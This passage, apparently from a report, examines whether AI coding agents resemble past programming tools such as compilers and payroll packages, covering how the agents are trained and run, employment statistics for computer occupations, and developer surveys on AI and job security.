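Brooks credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity, the largest of any tool, because so much of the work before them had been accidental. That gain could not be repeated. A further tenfold gain would require accidental difficulties to take up at least nine tenths of the remaining work, and Brooks did not believe that they did. He predicted that no single development in the following decade would bring a tenfold improvement.

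Brooks's arithmetic is sound, but it depends on his belief that the conceptual work took most of the time, and he offered no measurement of that. His distinction also doesn't establish that only people can do the essential part. A better notation will not make an overtime rule simpler, but that doesn't mean only a person can find out what the rule is. Brooks's doubts about whether AI could do such work concerned the techniques of 1986.

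His paper even gives a reason to think that a tool that only writes code can help with essential difficulty, by making it quicker to find out what people want. He wrote that deciding precisely what to build is the hardest part and that clients cannot do it until they have tried some versions, so he recommended building quick prototypes. Tebbutt had praised The Last One for a similar reason, because a user who disliked the result could change the design and generate a new program within minutes.

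### Spreadsheets and payroll packages

Both diagnoses allow that tools can take work away from programmers, and spreadsheets and simple databases took away a good deal in the same period. Brooks reported that people routinely used them for many jobs that would once have required custom COBOL programs. A sales manager who wanted a forecast in 1970 had to ask the data-processing department for a program. By 1986 the manager could put last year's figures in one column of a spreadsheet, type a growth formula in the next, and change one cell to try a different growth rate.

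This fits Parnas's remark, since spreadsheet formulas are a high-level language. Parnas was right that somebody still has to program, but that person may not be a professional programmer. In this case, the programmer who would have written the forecast was no longer needed for it.

Packaged software is a harder case for him, because the customer writes no program in any language. It is also an apparent counterexample to Brooks, since payroll rules are clearly an essential difficulty. Studies in the 1950s and 1960s repeatedly found that companies would not use standard payroll packages because their requirements differed too much, as Hopper had also expected. By the 1980s the packages were widely used. Brooks attributed the change to cheaper hardware, since the packages had not become much more flexible and companies' needs had not become any simpler. In 1960 a company buying a $2 million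 computer could justify spending another $250,000, an eighth of the machine's price, on a custom payroll program. A company buying a $50,000 office computer would have had to pay five times the machine's price for the same program, so it bought a package and changed its payroll procedures to fit.

The essential difficulty shrank here because customers gave up some of the requirements that caused it, not because a better tool solved it. A company that had once insisted on its own overtime rule accepted one that the package could handle, so nobody had to program the exception.

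Brooks thought the mass market for software was the most important long-run trend in the field. He pointed out that if *n* customers use copies of one program, its developers are in effect *n* times as productive. That would threaten programmers' jobs if each customer would otherwise have ordered its own program, but many would not have. Most buyers of a $50,000 computer would have kept doing payroll by hand rather than pay $250,000 for a custom program, so the packages they bought displaced clerks' work, if anyone's. Programmers were also needed to write and maintain the packages and the spreadsheet programs.

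### The numbers since 1970

The US Census Bureau first counted computer occupations in 1970. The figures below come from *Occupations in Information Technology* (Beckhusen, 2016), a report for the Bureau.

| Year | People in computer occupations | Share of the labor force | Occupations the Census distinguished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 450,000 | 0.6% | 3 |
| 1980 | 781,000 | 0.8% | 2 |
| 1990 | 1.5 million | 1.2% | 2 |
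| 2000 | 3.4 million | 2.5% | 8 |
| 2010 | 4.0 million | 2.5% | 12 |
| 2014 | 4.6 million | 2.9% | 12 |

The number of employed computer workers grew about tenfold in 44 years, while fourth-generation languages, CASE, software packages and spreadsheets came into use. That growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that any of these tools was ending the occupation. But the total doesn't show how many programmers employers would have hired without the tools, and it includes many people who don't write software, such as managers and support staff. In 2014, 25% of these workers (1.1 million people) were software developers, 9.9% (about 440,000) were computer programmers, and 4.3% were web developers.

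The changes in definition make it hard to track programmers and developers separately over the decades. Between 1990 and 2000, the Census Bureau split two occupations into eight. To compare years, Beckhusen used estimated rates to convert the older figures to the 2010 categories. For example, the number of "computer network architects" in 2000 is 26% of one old category plus 2% of another. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles its own series, began tracking programmers in 1972 and changed its categories and methods in 1983 and 2000. In The Computer Boys' *How many programmers are there?*, the historian Nathan Ensmenger doubts that these figures are at all accurate, partly because many people who programmed did not think of themselves mainly as programmers.

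### The jobs that did shrink

Several narrower jobs did disappear or decline. O'Reilly's *The End of Programming as We Know It* describes the field's history as a series of such endings, including the jobs of connecting circuits by hand and entering binary code by flipping switches, and argues that AI will bring another. Its description of past tools is fair, but its prediction about AI is an extrapolation from them.

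The separate job of coder was the first to disappear, after compilers arrived. By 1981 it was rare enough for Tebbutt to joke about it. He wrote that a program coder, if there was such a person, "and I have heard of one", would have to find another job, perhaps running The Last One for the analysts. Nobody knows how many coders there once were, because the job had largely merged into programming before the Census Bureau began to count.

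Keypunch operators, who typed programs and data onto punched cards, lost their work because of terminals, not programming tools. Terminals let programmers and clerks type directly into the computer.

The official category "computer programmers" is shrinking. Data USA's *Computer programmers (Legacy)*, which draws on Census Bureau surveys, counts 438,674 people in 2014 and 429,040 in 2017. Data USA's newer series falls from 427,639 in 2018 to 297,506 in 2024, a drop of 30% in six years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' count for 2024 is less than half that year's Data USA figure. The Census Bureau asks people to describe their own work, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics relies largely on employers, and the two evidently classify different people as programmers.

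Ensmenger attributes part of the decline after 2000 to relabeling, as newer categories such as "software developer" took in people whom statisticians would earlier have counted as programmers. The Census Bureau's 2014 survey counted 1.1 million software developers, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2025 figures show about 1.7 million software developer jobs, so the category could have absorbed many programmers. But these totals do not show how many programmers moved into it and how many left the field, because they do not track individuals.

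## How do AI coding agents differ from compilers?

Compilers, fourth-generation languages and The Last One turned a user's input into a program by following rules that developers had written. A coding agent is built around a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model learned to program from examples and practice rather than from rules written by developers.

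### Learning from public code

Editors could complete code long before language models. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to IntelliSense, a 1996 Visual Basic feature that suggested names to fit at the cursor. IntelliSense looked the names up in a table, so it could not write new logic.

In 2021 OpenAI made Codex by further training GPT-3, a general language model, on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In this kind of training, the model receives the start of a file and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. After training on enough files, the model can write a function from a description of it. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 short test problems on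 its first attempt.

Copilot, which GitHub built on Codex (GitHub, 2021), suggested whole lines or functions as a programmer typed. A model trained only by imitation, like Codex, learns what programmers usually write in a given place. That code often works, but nothing in the training checks whether it runs.

### Learning from tests

Reinforcement learning adds that check. The model attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, describe how they did this at Surge AI, starting from a model called Kimi K2.7 Code that could already program. Most of their 1,700 tasks consisted of a real software project, a request for a change and two groups of tests. The first group checked the new behavior, and the model could not see it.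 The second checked that everything else still worked. The score was:

reward = (new tests passed ÷ all new tests) × (1 if every old test still passes, otherwise 0)

An attempt that passes 3 of 12 new tests scores 0.25, but one that passes all 12 and breaks 1 of 100 old tests scores 0. The model made eight attempts at each task, and training favored those that scored above the group's average. Without partial credit, training would waste many tasks. If each attempt has a 10% chance of complete success, all eight fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸), and the model learns nothing from the task because all eight get the same score.

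A model trained this way learns to pass tests, which is the same as doing what the customer wanted only if the tests are good. Developers have begun to automate the writing of tests as well. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the model's developers had other models write candidate tests and kept the ones with the most agreement. This voting removes stray mistakes but not those that most of the models share.

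### The loop

A language model only produces text. To make an agent, developers put the model inside an ordinary program, which they call a harness, that can carry out commands. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the steps for OpenAI's current agent, which reuses the name Codex. Suppose somebody asks it to let customers of an online shop cancel an order:

1. The harness combines the request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends all of this to the model.
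2. The model replies with a command, such as a search for files that mention orders.
3. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back to the model.
4. The model replies with more commands, to read the files, change them and run the tests. If a test fails, the error message becomes part of the text, and the next reply can be a correction.
5. When the model replies with a message to the user and no command, the harness stops.

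An agent can run hundreds of commands to complete one request. The model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness shortens the record of the work when it grows too long. When the agent writes in a compiled language, one of the commands runs the compiler, and the error messages help the model correct its code.

The idea of such a loop is more than sixty years old. Shrager, Pitman and Golec (2026) used a coding agent for much of the work of getting Herbert Simon's 1961 Heuristic Compiler running again, as described in *Executable Archaeology of Programs That Model Programming*. Simon's program started from a description of what a routine should do, applied a method that might bring the routine closer to that description, and tested for progress. One of its two main methods had only two operations, LOAD and REPLACE, and the program stopped as soon as a step failed to help.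 A modern agent can try a much wider range of steps because its model proposes each one from what it has learned.

### From lines to whole tasks

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* describes a chat window, later added to Copilot, that answered questions about a company's code and helped with debugging. From 2023, programmers could tell the editor Cursor what to change and then review its changes. In May 2025, GitHub let users assign Copilot an issue, a written request for a fix or a feature, "just as you would another developer" (GitHub, 2025). Copilot edited the project, ran the tests and asked for a review. That month, OpenAI's Codex typically took 1 to 30 minutes per task, according to *Introducing Codex* (2025). *The Factory Model*, a later essay, describes agents that work from a specification for several hours and increasingly for days.

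Some programmers no longer read the code that AI agents write. They describe what they want and judge the program by running it, a practice they call "vibe coding." Michels and colleagues cite one developer who ran about a hundred agents on a single project and read none of the code.

### A formula and a request

Given the same coefficients A, B and C, the FORTRAN statement for one root of a quadratic equation gives the same answer, apart from rounding in the last digits, whichever correct compiler translates it. The compiler chooses details such as which register holds an intermediate result, but these choices otherwise affect only the program's speed and size. The programmer has already decided everything else that affects the answer.

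"Let customers cancel an order" settles very little. Suppose a customer has paid $88 for a $50 lamp, a $30 book and $8 shipping. The shop sent the lamp on Tuesday, the book is still in the warehouse, and the customer clicks "cancel" on Wednesday. Before anyone can write the program, somebody or something has to decide:

- whether the deadline for canceling an item is when the shop packs it, ships it or delivers it
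- whether the customer gets the shipping fee back
- whether the refund is in money or store credit
- whether the lamp counts as in stock now or only once it has come back.

With three possible deadlines and two answers to each of the other questions, at least 24 different programs fit the request. One agent might write a program that refunds $88 and immediately puts both items back in stock. Another might write one that cancels only the book, refunds $30 and treats the lamp as a return. Both programs run and let customers cancel an order, but the first will offer the lamp to other customers while it is still in a delivery van.

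A compiler preserves the meaning of the code a programmer has written, whereas an agent has to decide part of what the program should do. Its training makes those decisions plausible but not necessarily correct. If an agent is writing refund code for a shop, it can find some answers in the shop's returns policy or existing refund code, and it can ask the user. Otherwise it makes a choice itself, and the shop may not find out what it chose until a customer complains.

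Josh Bleecher Snyder of exe.dev, which rents out computers for running agents, ran into this on a harder problem. Bleecher Snyder had several agents separately build a server that looks up internet addresses in many regions. The agents asked plenty of questions, but Bleecher Snyder (2026), in *Claude Is Not a Compiler*, called it "shocking" how many important decisions they had made differently without asking. For example, they disagreed about what the regional copies should do if the central database went back to an earlier state. Bleecher Snyder chose a rule, wrote it down, and repeated the exercise twice before building the final version from the accumulated notes.

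### Does it matter that the output varies?

A compiler normally turns the same source into the same output every time. An agent can write a different program on each run from the same prompt, mainly because its language model draws each token at random from the more probable ones. Trail of Bits, a software security firm, argues in *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) that a compiler's contract with the programmer is to be deterministic and preserve the program's meaning, and that language models offer no such guarantee.

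Preserving meaning matters much more than repeatability. The random choices in the first FORTRAN compiler did no harm, because they could change only a program's speed. Developers could also make a language model repeatable, with some loss of performance, by always taking the most probable token and fixing the order of the arithmetic. The model would then write the same cancellation program every time it received the same request, but it would still have chosen the refund rule itself. A small change in the wording of the request might produce a different rule.

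*But LLMs are not deterministic!*, an essay defending the comparison with compilers, replies that engineers have always built reliable systems from unreliable parts. That is true, but they could usually tell when a part had failed. For example, a computer can detect a damaged message by checking a sum sent with it. But people can't tell that a program's refund rule is wrong unless someone has specified the right one.

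Faults are also harder to fix in a learned system. Backus's team could trace a FORTRAN error to particular instructions in the compiler and correct them. A language model that writes a bad refund rule has no equivalent line of code to correct. Its developers can train it further, or users can give it written guidance, but the error may still come back.

### Must anyone read the code?

In *Coding agents as the new compilers*, Dash (2026) argues that programmers will come to treat code as they now treat assembly language. Dash began programming when people still wrote assembly, and remembers colleagues who at first inspected their compilers' output. They gradually came to trust it and stopped looking, and few newcomers learned assembly at all. Dash expects teams using agents to write specifications, give the agents enough context, pay for enough redundant attempts to survive failures, and enforce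 tests, including tests by people with "a named, accountable party". In *Agentic Coding*, Rizvi-Martel (2026) likewise expects future developers to "code" requirements in natural language, and compares resistance to agents with the mistrust that met earlier layers of abstraction.

OpenAI gave the opposite advice when it introduced its agent in 2025, calling it "essential" for users to review all of the agent's code before using it. Agents have improved a great deal since then. History also partly supports Dash's case, since people did stop reading compiler output, and distrust of a new tool is poor evidence that it will fail.

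But the doubts of the 1950s were largely about speed, which anyone could check by timing the programs. Programmers could also stop reading the compiler's output because a compiler applies the same rules to everyone's program, so each correction helped all its users and trust grew with use. An agent may write a new refund rule each time. A thousand good programs make it more likely that the next one will be good, but they don't establish that it refunds the right amount. Dash's accountable human testers would have to catch a wrong amount, which requires knowing the right one.

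*Why write code in 2026* (Turnbull, 2026) gives a different reason to keep working with the code itself. AI generates the vast majority of Turnbull's code, but Turnbull still writes some by hand to think directly in code, "not proxied through English". Turnbull finds that only reading and approving an agent's changes weakens the sense of ownership and lets poor work through. This is one programmer's experience, but it bears on OpenAI's advice, because a review does little good if the reviewer isn't paying attention.

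### Dijkstra's argument

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra objected to programming in ordinary language decades before it was practical. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (Dijkstra, 1979), he answered people who blamed the difficulty of programming on its strict notation and thought people would have less to do if the machine did the work of understanding English.

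Dijkstra replied that a badly chosen interface can add to the total work of both people and machines, because they also have to communicate across it. Formal notation keeps the interface narrow, he argued, and its few simple rules exclude "all sorts of nonsense" that people can hardly avoid in their native languages. His main evidence was the history of mathematics. Greek mathematics got stuck because it stayed verbal and pictorial, he wrote, while the symbols of Vieta, Descartes and others let schoolchildren do what had once taken genius. He guessed that if computers had accepted only ordinary language from the start, computer scientists would have spent their time working their way back to a formal system.

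Dijkstra also suspected that machines programmed in ordinary language would be as hard to build as to use. Developers have since built them, and many people use them. Agents can also question an instruction that makes no sense, whereas the machines he knew simply carried it out. The user of an agent still ends up with code, a formal text that people can test and inspect. *From Everything-is-a-File to Files-Are-All-You-Need* (2026) gives this as one reason coding models work well, since a database query is unambiguous in a way that "find the relevant customer records" is not.

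Dijkstra's point about precision has held up better. Bleecher Snyder started with a loose sketch and ended with a document of settled rules, a small version of the progression Dijkstra imagined.

Notation also affects how well AI agents program. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) reports an experiment with Brainfuck, a deliberately cumbersome language close to machine level. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 27 of 80 problems when it had to write Brainfuck directly, and 64 when it could write a Python program that generated the Brainfuck. GPT-5.4 went from 29 to 79. The agents gained from a high-level language much as programmers gained from FORTRAN. But the experiment compares a good formal notation with a bad one, so it doesn't settle whether people should give their instructions in English.

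### Tests, types and specifications

People can take decisions back from an agent by writing them in a form that a machine can check. The shop could add a test that cancels the $88 order on Wednesday and checks that the program refunds $30 and leaves the number of lamps in stock unchanged. If the program refunds $88, the test fails and the agent has to correct the program.

Types restrict the values a piece of data can have, which lets compilers catch other mistakes. If an order must be "paid", "packed", "shipped" or "delivered", some compilers can reject a program that has no rule for packed orders, but they cannot check whether a rule is good.

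Tests cover only the cases someone thought of, and an agent that misreads a request may write tests with the same misreading. Mehta and colleagues found this in Kimi before its extra training. In one task, it had to allow default values in both named and unnamed functions. It handled only unnamed ones, and every test it wrote used an unnamed function, so its tests missed the error and the hidden tests failed. In another, it built nearly all of a feature with 20 requirements but put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests. After training, the model wrote its tests from the request and got both tasks right. The researchers chose these cases from tasks the model had newly learned to solve, so the cases show how it improved but not how often it still makes such mistakes.

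A longer specification leaves less for the agent to make up. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) had Claude Code build a simple coding agent from a 926-word specification, then had the new agent build another from the same text. Both agents worked, and Monperrus concluded that engineers should review and preserve the specification and treat the code as disposable. To find gaps in the specification, he recommended giving it to two engineers or two models and checking whether their programs behave alike, much as Bleecher Snyder did.

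Monperrus compares his experiment to a compiler that compiles itself. The comparison is loose, because a compiler's source code contains all of its rules for translation, while the agent in this experiment was a single Python file that sent text to a language model and acted on the replies. The model did the translating, and the 926-word specification did not describe the model. Monperrus notes that older and smaller models fail at the task. He leaves open how well the method works for much longer specifications, but cites one encouraging case, a specification of about 34,900 words from the company StrongDM.

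*Agents as Software* (2026) discusses a stricter arrangement in which agents only generate code, and the code must be mathematically proved to meet a formal specification before it runs. This process, called formal verification, would provide something like a compiler's guarantee of preserved meaning, but only for the step from specification to code. Someone would still have to decide the refund rule before the specification could be written. The more a specification includes about how the program should do its work, the closer writing it comes to what Parnas called programming.

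### If agents also take on design and requirements

Bleecher Snyder calls an agent "better" than a compiler because it can work at every level, from business strategy to machine code. In July 2026 he thought an agent could not yet do most of the individual jobs as well as an experienced specialist, but could do all of them without scheduling meetings. An agent with access to the shop's records could do part of what Hopper called analysis. It could look up how the staff handled the last 500 cancellations, find that they nearly always refunded the shipping fee, and propose that as the rule.

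No compiler could do that, however well it translated code. The growth in programming jobs after compilers is therefore weaker evidence about how agents will affect those jobs than about how another programming language would.

Only some of the remaining decisions require programming knowledge. A shop manager can choose a refund rule without knowing how to program. But few managers would have known what to do about a database that reverts to an earlier state, or thought to check whether the agents had agreed about it.

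## Is software engineering unusually prone to displacing itself?

Programmers built the coding agents, and the agents can now attempt most stages of software work. But people in many occupations improve their own tools, so the claim that software engineering displaces itself needs a reason why software should be different. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The people who make programming tools are programmers, so they know the work and use the tools themselves.
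2. The work is digital, and much of its history is public.
3. A computer can often check the result by running it.
4. No license or law reserves the work to people.
5. New tools spread quickly and at little cost.
6. Programmers will therefore automate their own tasks earlier and faster than other occupations automate theirs.

The conclusion concerns tasks, not jobs, and none of the five premises bears on how much extra software customers will order.

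### Toolmakers who use their own tools

In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, held 53 interviews and studied how its staff used Claude Code. It concluded that AI was "radically changing" developers' work and causing hope and concern. Shibu (2025) quoted one response in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*: "I'm coming to work to put myself ...".

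Engineers who use their own coding tools every day can find and fix faults sooner. An engineer whose agent keeps breaking the same test notices immediately and may be able to fix the agent that afternoon, while a company that makes software for hospitals has to learn about faults from doctors.

Still, toolmakers know their own kind of programming best. Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*, surveyed 57 people at a technology company and found that those in research wanted the tools almost solely for productivity, while many in consulting wanted help understanding existing code. An engineer at a young AI company seldom has to work out what a 40-year-old COBOL payroll program does, and so may be slow to notice that an agent is bad at it.

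### A public record of the work

Programmers usually store code in systems that record every change, who made it and often why. A model can therefore learn from the code before a repair, the code after it and the tests that only the repaired code passes. A surgeon leaves notes on an operation but no comparable record of each movement, and most legal advice is confidential.

Translators and journalists also publish enormous amounts of digital text, but software's record is unusual because it includes so many intermediate steps. It also has large gaps, because companies keep much of their code private and even public projects seldom record the meetings where people decide what the software should do, such as whether to refund a customer's shipping fee.

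### Results that a computer can check

Toolmakers train models with automatic tests as the reward, and users rely on automatic checks too. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% of the 14,304 people who answered a question about trust said they trusted AI output when they could easily verify it. Only 7% said they trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions.

Fast feedback is an advantage in automating software. A test can show within seconds that a program is broken, while a lawyer may wait a year to learn whether an argument persuaded a court, and a doctor may never learn whether a patient would have recovered without treatment. Tests can still miss some errors, such as an incorrect refund rule.

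### No license to write software

In *Is There Another System?*, the pseudonymous columnist Kode Vicious gives two reasons why software changes faster than many other fields: the work depends little on the physical world, and "the fallout from our mistakes goes mostly unregulated and unpunished". In most places, anyone may write and sell a program. Regulators control software in aircraft and medical devices, but they mainly set requirements for the product and how a company develops it, and don't require programmers to be licensed.

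US states, by contrast, license doctors and lawyers. Licensing protects fewer jobs than it might seem to. A licensed lawyer must take responsibility for a document review, which guarantees work for that lawyer, but the firm can use software to review 10,000 documents that a team of junior lawyers would once have read.

*AI in the Workplace* (2026), a small interview study of IT and healthcare workers, reports that four healthcare workers expected their jobs to be secure because doctors would remain the "brains" and keep responsibility for patients, while three expected their job security to decline. Among the IT workers, four expected their jobs to be secure and three expected to lose them. The sample is far too small to compare the occupations, but these healthcare workers weren't noticeably more confident than the IT workers.

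### How fast and how cheaply the tools spread

Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% of developers in its annual survey used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Agent use grew even faster, almost doubling to 59% by May 2026, according to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), while the share of users who saw cost as a barrier fell from 53% to 38%. Greif's *The Most Concerning AI Risk of 2026* (2026) found that the AI-generated share of web developers' code rose from 28% to 54% in a year. Kode Vicious points out that new bridge-building methods, by contrast, take years or decades to spread.

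"At little cost" is only partly true, though. A company can copy a compiler almost for free and run it cheaply, but an agent needs computing power for every request. The News International's *AI is reshaping software engineering, here's what developers say* (2026), which summarizes a Business Insider investigation, describes companies that set up leaderboards in May 2026 to encourage staff to use as much AI as possible. By the end of the month, Uber's chief operating officer said the rising costs were becoming unacceptable, and Amazon had shut down its leaderboard. In June, companies began trying to contain costs. Agents are cheap to start using, but a company that uses them heavily can reach the limit of its budget, which did not happen with compilers.

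### Chips, machine tools, medicine and law

Chip design is probably the closest comparison. In *AI coding*, a blog post written with AI assistance, Godbolt (2025) recalls that the engineers who designed the 6502 processor in the 1970s drew its roughly 3,500 transistors by hand on acetate sheets. Engineers later used software to do the layout. Apple's M2 Ultra has more than 134 billion transistors, about 38 million times as many. Much of a modern chip repeats the same blocks, so the work of drawing it by hand would not grow in proportion, but nobody could have built such chips without automating the layout.

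Godbolt concludes that automation transformed semiconductor jobs rather than eliminating them. He gives no employment figures, so his example shows that chips grew more complex, but not how many people designed them. He also notes that the analogy is weak in one respect, because layout software mainly helped designers cope with scale, while AI sometimes supplies ideas too. When he asked Claude Code for an impressive feature and suggested tests, it proposed several more entertaining ones for his presentation.

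Machine-tool builders use lathes and milling machines to make lathes and milling machines, so they know the work at least as well as programmers know theirs. But their products are heavy and expensive, and factories keep them for decades. Until the 1950s, much of a machinist's skill also went unrecorded. In 1952 engineers at MIT demonstrated a milling machine that followed instructions on punched tape. The machine took over guiding the cut, but someone now had to prepare the tape.

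| | Software | Chip design | Machine tools | Medicine and law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do toolmakers do the work themselves? | Yes | Often | Yes | Seldom |
| Is there a public digital record? | Very large | Mostly secret | Little | Partial, with much confidential |
| Can a machine check results quickly? | Often | Often, by simulation | Often, by measuring parts | Seldom |
| Does a license reserve the work? | No | No | No | Yes, in part |
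| Do new tools spread quickly? | Yes, at a running cost | Fairly, at a high price | Slowly | Unevenly |

Software stands out most clearly for its public record and the speed at which its tools spread. Other occupations match it on each of the other three premises, but few combine all five. This combination is a good reason to expect programmers' tasks to be among the first that AI takes over, but a much weaker reason to expect programmers to be the first to lose their jobs or the last to benefit from automation.

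### From shared code to training data

Programmers supplied much of the material from which the models learned to program, mostly without intending to. OpenAI trained Codex on code from GitHub that people had posted so that others could use, study or improve it. Many had chosen licenses that require credit, and some had chosen ones that require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code.

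Stack Overflow, a site where volunteers answer programming questions, went through a similar change. It now advertises its archive to AI developers as "decades of verified, technical knowledge to boost AI performance and trust". The company complains in *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) that AI tools use its answers without always crediting the people who wrote them. The volunteers usually gained something from answering, such as reputation or the pleasure of helping, but they were not negotiating over a tool that might compete with them.

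Programmers have since nearly stopped asking questions there. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports 986 new questions in September 2026, compared with about 207,000 in the peak month of March 2014. That was 99.1% below the 2022 level. The decline began years before ChatGPT, so AI doesn't explain all of it, but an earlier study cited in the paper found a further drop relative to comparable forums after ChatGPT's release. Answers from AI tools usually stay private, so other programmers can't look them up.

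Open-source projects may face a related problem. Malo and colleagues predict, from a theoretical model rather than measurements, that when programmers use free code through AI, its maintainers get less of the feedback and rewards that keep them going. A programmer who picks a library by hand might report a bug or pay for support, while one whose agent picks it may not know its name.

Toolmakers also pay programmers for training material. The news site Semafor reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had taken on about 1,000 contractors, many in Latin America and Eastern Europe, and that about 40% of them were programmers creating examples of software work. Those programmers come closer to knowingly training a replacement than someone who posted a library in 2012, though the replacement may compete mainly with people they don't know.

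### Why programmers take part

Suppose that a coding tool is worth $2,000 a year to the programmer who uses it, through saved effort and a better chance of keeping a job. Suppose also that if nearly everyone uses it, demand for programmers falls enough to cost each of them $3,000 a year, whether or not they use it themselves. One programmer then faces these payoffs:

| | Few others use the tool | Nearly all others use it |
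|---|---|---|
| The programmer doesn't use it | $0 | −$3,000 |
| The programmer uses it | +$2,000 | −$1,000 |

Using the tool leaves the programmer $2,000 better off, whatever the others do. But if everyone uses it, each ends up $1,000 worse off than if they had all abstained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Abstaining alone achieves almost nothing. If the loss grows in proportion to the number of users, one extra user among 1.7 million programmers costs each of them about a fifth of a cent a year.

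These amounts are invented, and the dilemma depends on them. If widespread use cost each programmer $1,000 instead of $3,000, each would gain $1,000. If cheaper software raised demand for programmers, even those who refused the tool might gain. So the table shows why programmers would adopt a tool that hurt them as a group, but it gives no evidence that this tool hurts them.

There is better evidence that individuals believe they gain. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), 89% of the Microsoft developers surveyed said that AI helped them "a lot" or "quite a bit" in their daily work. That figure is based on answers from only about 330 of the 4,000 people invited, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. Vukovic and colleagues found that 44 of their 57 respondents estimated a productivity gain of at least 25%. In *A shockingly high number of developers say they would pick unlimited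 AI*, Hale (2026) reports developers choosing unlimited access to AI over a 10% raise.

Fear about jobs also leads people to use AI more. *Many developers are using AI just to show off to their boss* (Cawley, 2026) reports that most developers in one survey feared losing their jobs if they didn't use AI. *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that some students think models program about as well as junior developers, and that their anxiety encourages them to take more AI courses and use AI more. That is a sensible response for each student, even if it makes the tools spread faster.

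Programmers also automate out of habit and professional pride. Kode Vicious's column runs under the line "Computer science is the study of what can be automated". Few other occupations treat removing one's own work as a sign of competence, but programmers tend to think poorly of a colleague who repeats a dull task every week instead of scripting it.

Engineers at toolmakers have a further incentive to automate their own work because their employers commonly pay them partly in shares. Suppose an engineer holds $400,000 in shares, and a successful agent doubles the shares' value but reduces the engineer's future earnings by $150,000. The engineer is still $250,000 ahead. A developer at one of the agent's corporate customers could lose the same earnings with no shares to offset the loss. If the toolmaker's engineer quit in protest, the company could hire somebody else.

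### What developers expect for their jobs

Developers appear less worried about their own jobs than about the occupation. In *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025), a survey of 204 practitioners, 62% doubted that AI would replace their own role within five years and 21% saw a threat, but 54% thought the job market might shrink. If the same people answered both questions, at least 16% thought the market might shrink but doubted that AI would replace them. They could all be right, since a market can shrink by a tenth while most people keep their jobs, but some may simply be assuming that others will lose theirs.

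In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 64% of developers said AI was no threat to their jobs, down from 68% a year earlier (Tech Brew, 2025).

Devographics' *State of Devs 2026* (2026) asked developers between July and September 2026 how likely they were to have to change careers within five years for reasons beyond their control. Of the 5,334 who answered, 26% thought it likely, 50% thought it unlikely and 24% thought the chances about even. The question didn't mention AI, and nearly one in ten of the survey's respondents had lost a job in a layoff during the previous nine months, so some may have been thinking of the economy or their employer.

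Other recent surveys find more concern about the quality of the career than about its disappearance. Woollacott (2026), in *Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology*, describes a survey of 1,000 developers in five countries by the software company Adaptavist. Nearly half said that AI was making software development a less attractive career, and three in ten said it was already hurting their progress. Their complaints included fewer chances to learn by doing and the work of checking AI's output. In *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), however, insecurity about whether software careers would remain viable came up more often than changes in developers' roles (55 to 36).

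Yet 82% of IT professionals in a European survey with 15,729 responses still thought learning to code was worthwhile (Salivio, 2026, *AI use rises as developers still value coding skills*). DevITJobs, which published the survey, analyzes and advertises IT jobs, so its respondents may be more invested in the field than most.

Opinions of AI itself are also divided. Stack Overflow's 2026 survey found that 62% of respondents viewed using it at work favorably, while Devographics found that 49% were positive and 42% negative toward AI overall. Respondents chose whether to take part in these surveys, and the questions differ too much to show a trend. Both suggest that a developer can like the tool, use it daily and still worry about its effect on jobs, as we would expect from the payoff table.

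### Resistance

Some programmers have organized to resist AI, but the best-known examples concern licenses, credit and quality more than jobs. In November 2022 a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, arguing that Copilot reproduced open-source code without the credit its licenses required. By mid-2024 the judge had dismissed most of their claims. In the summer of 2023 volunteer moderators at Stack Overflow went on strike because the company had restricted their power to remove answers they suspected AI had written. The open-source projects Gentoo and NetBSD banned AI-generated contributions in 2024.

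Hollywood's screenwriters achieved more by bargaining over the work itself. After their 2023 strike, the studios agreed not to require writers to use AI. Their union covered most of the writers the studios wanted to hire. Few American programmers belong to a union, and no licensing body can stop an employer from using an AI agent or hiring someone who will use one. A programmer who refuses alone bears the full burden of refusing and, as in the payoff table, does very little to protect the rest of the occupation.

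Individual discontent is easier to find. 404 Media's *Software Developers Say AI Is Rotting Their Brains* quotes developers who feel that using AI at work is eroding their skills. 404 Media let them speak anonymously because they had signed nondisclosure agreements or feared retaliation by their employers.

### Who keeps the saved time

Kode Vicious jokingly advises a programmer who could write a system to do their own job either to find something more challenging or to write it, "not tell your bosses" and read novels on full salary. As the second option illustrates, a programmer can automate a task without losing the job. Whether the programmer gains from automation depends largely on who controls the saved time.

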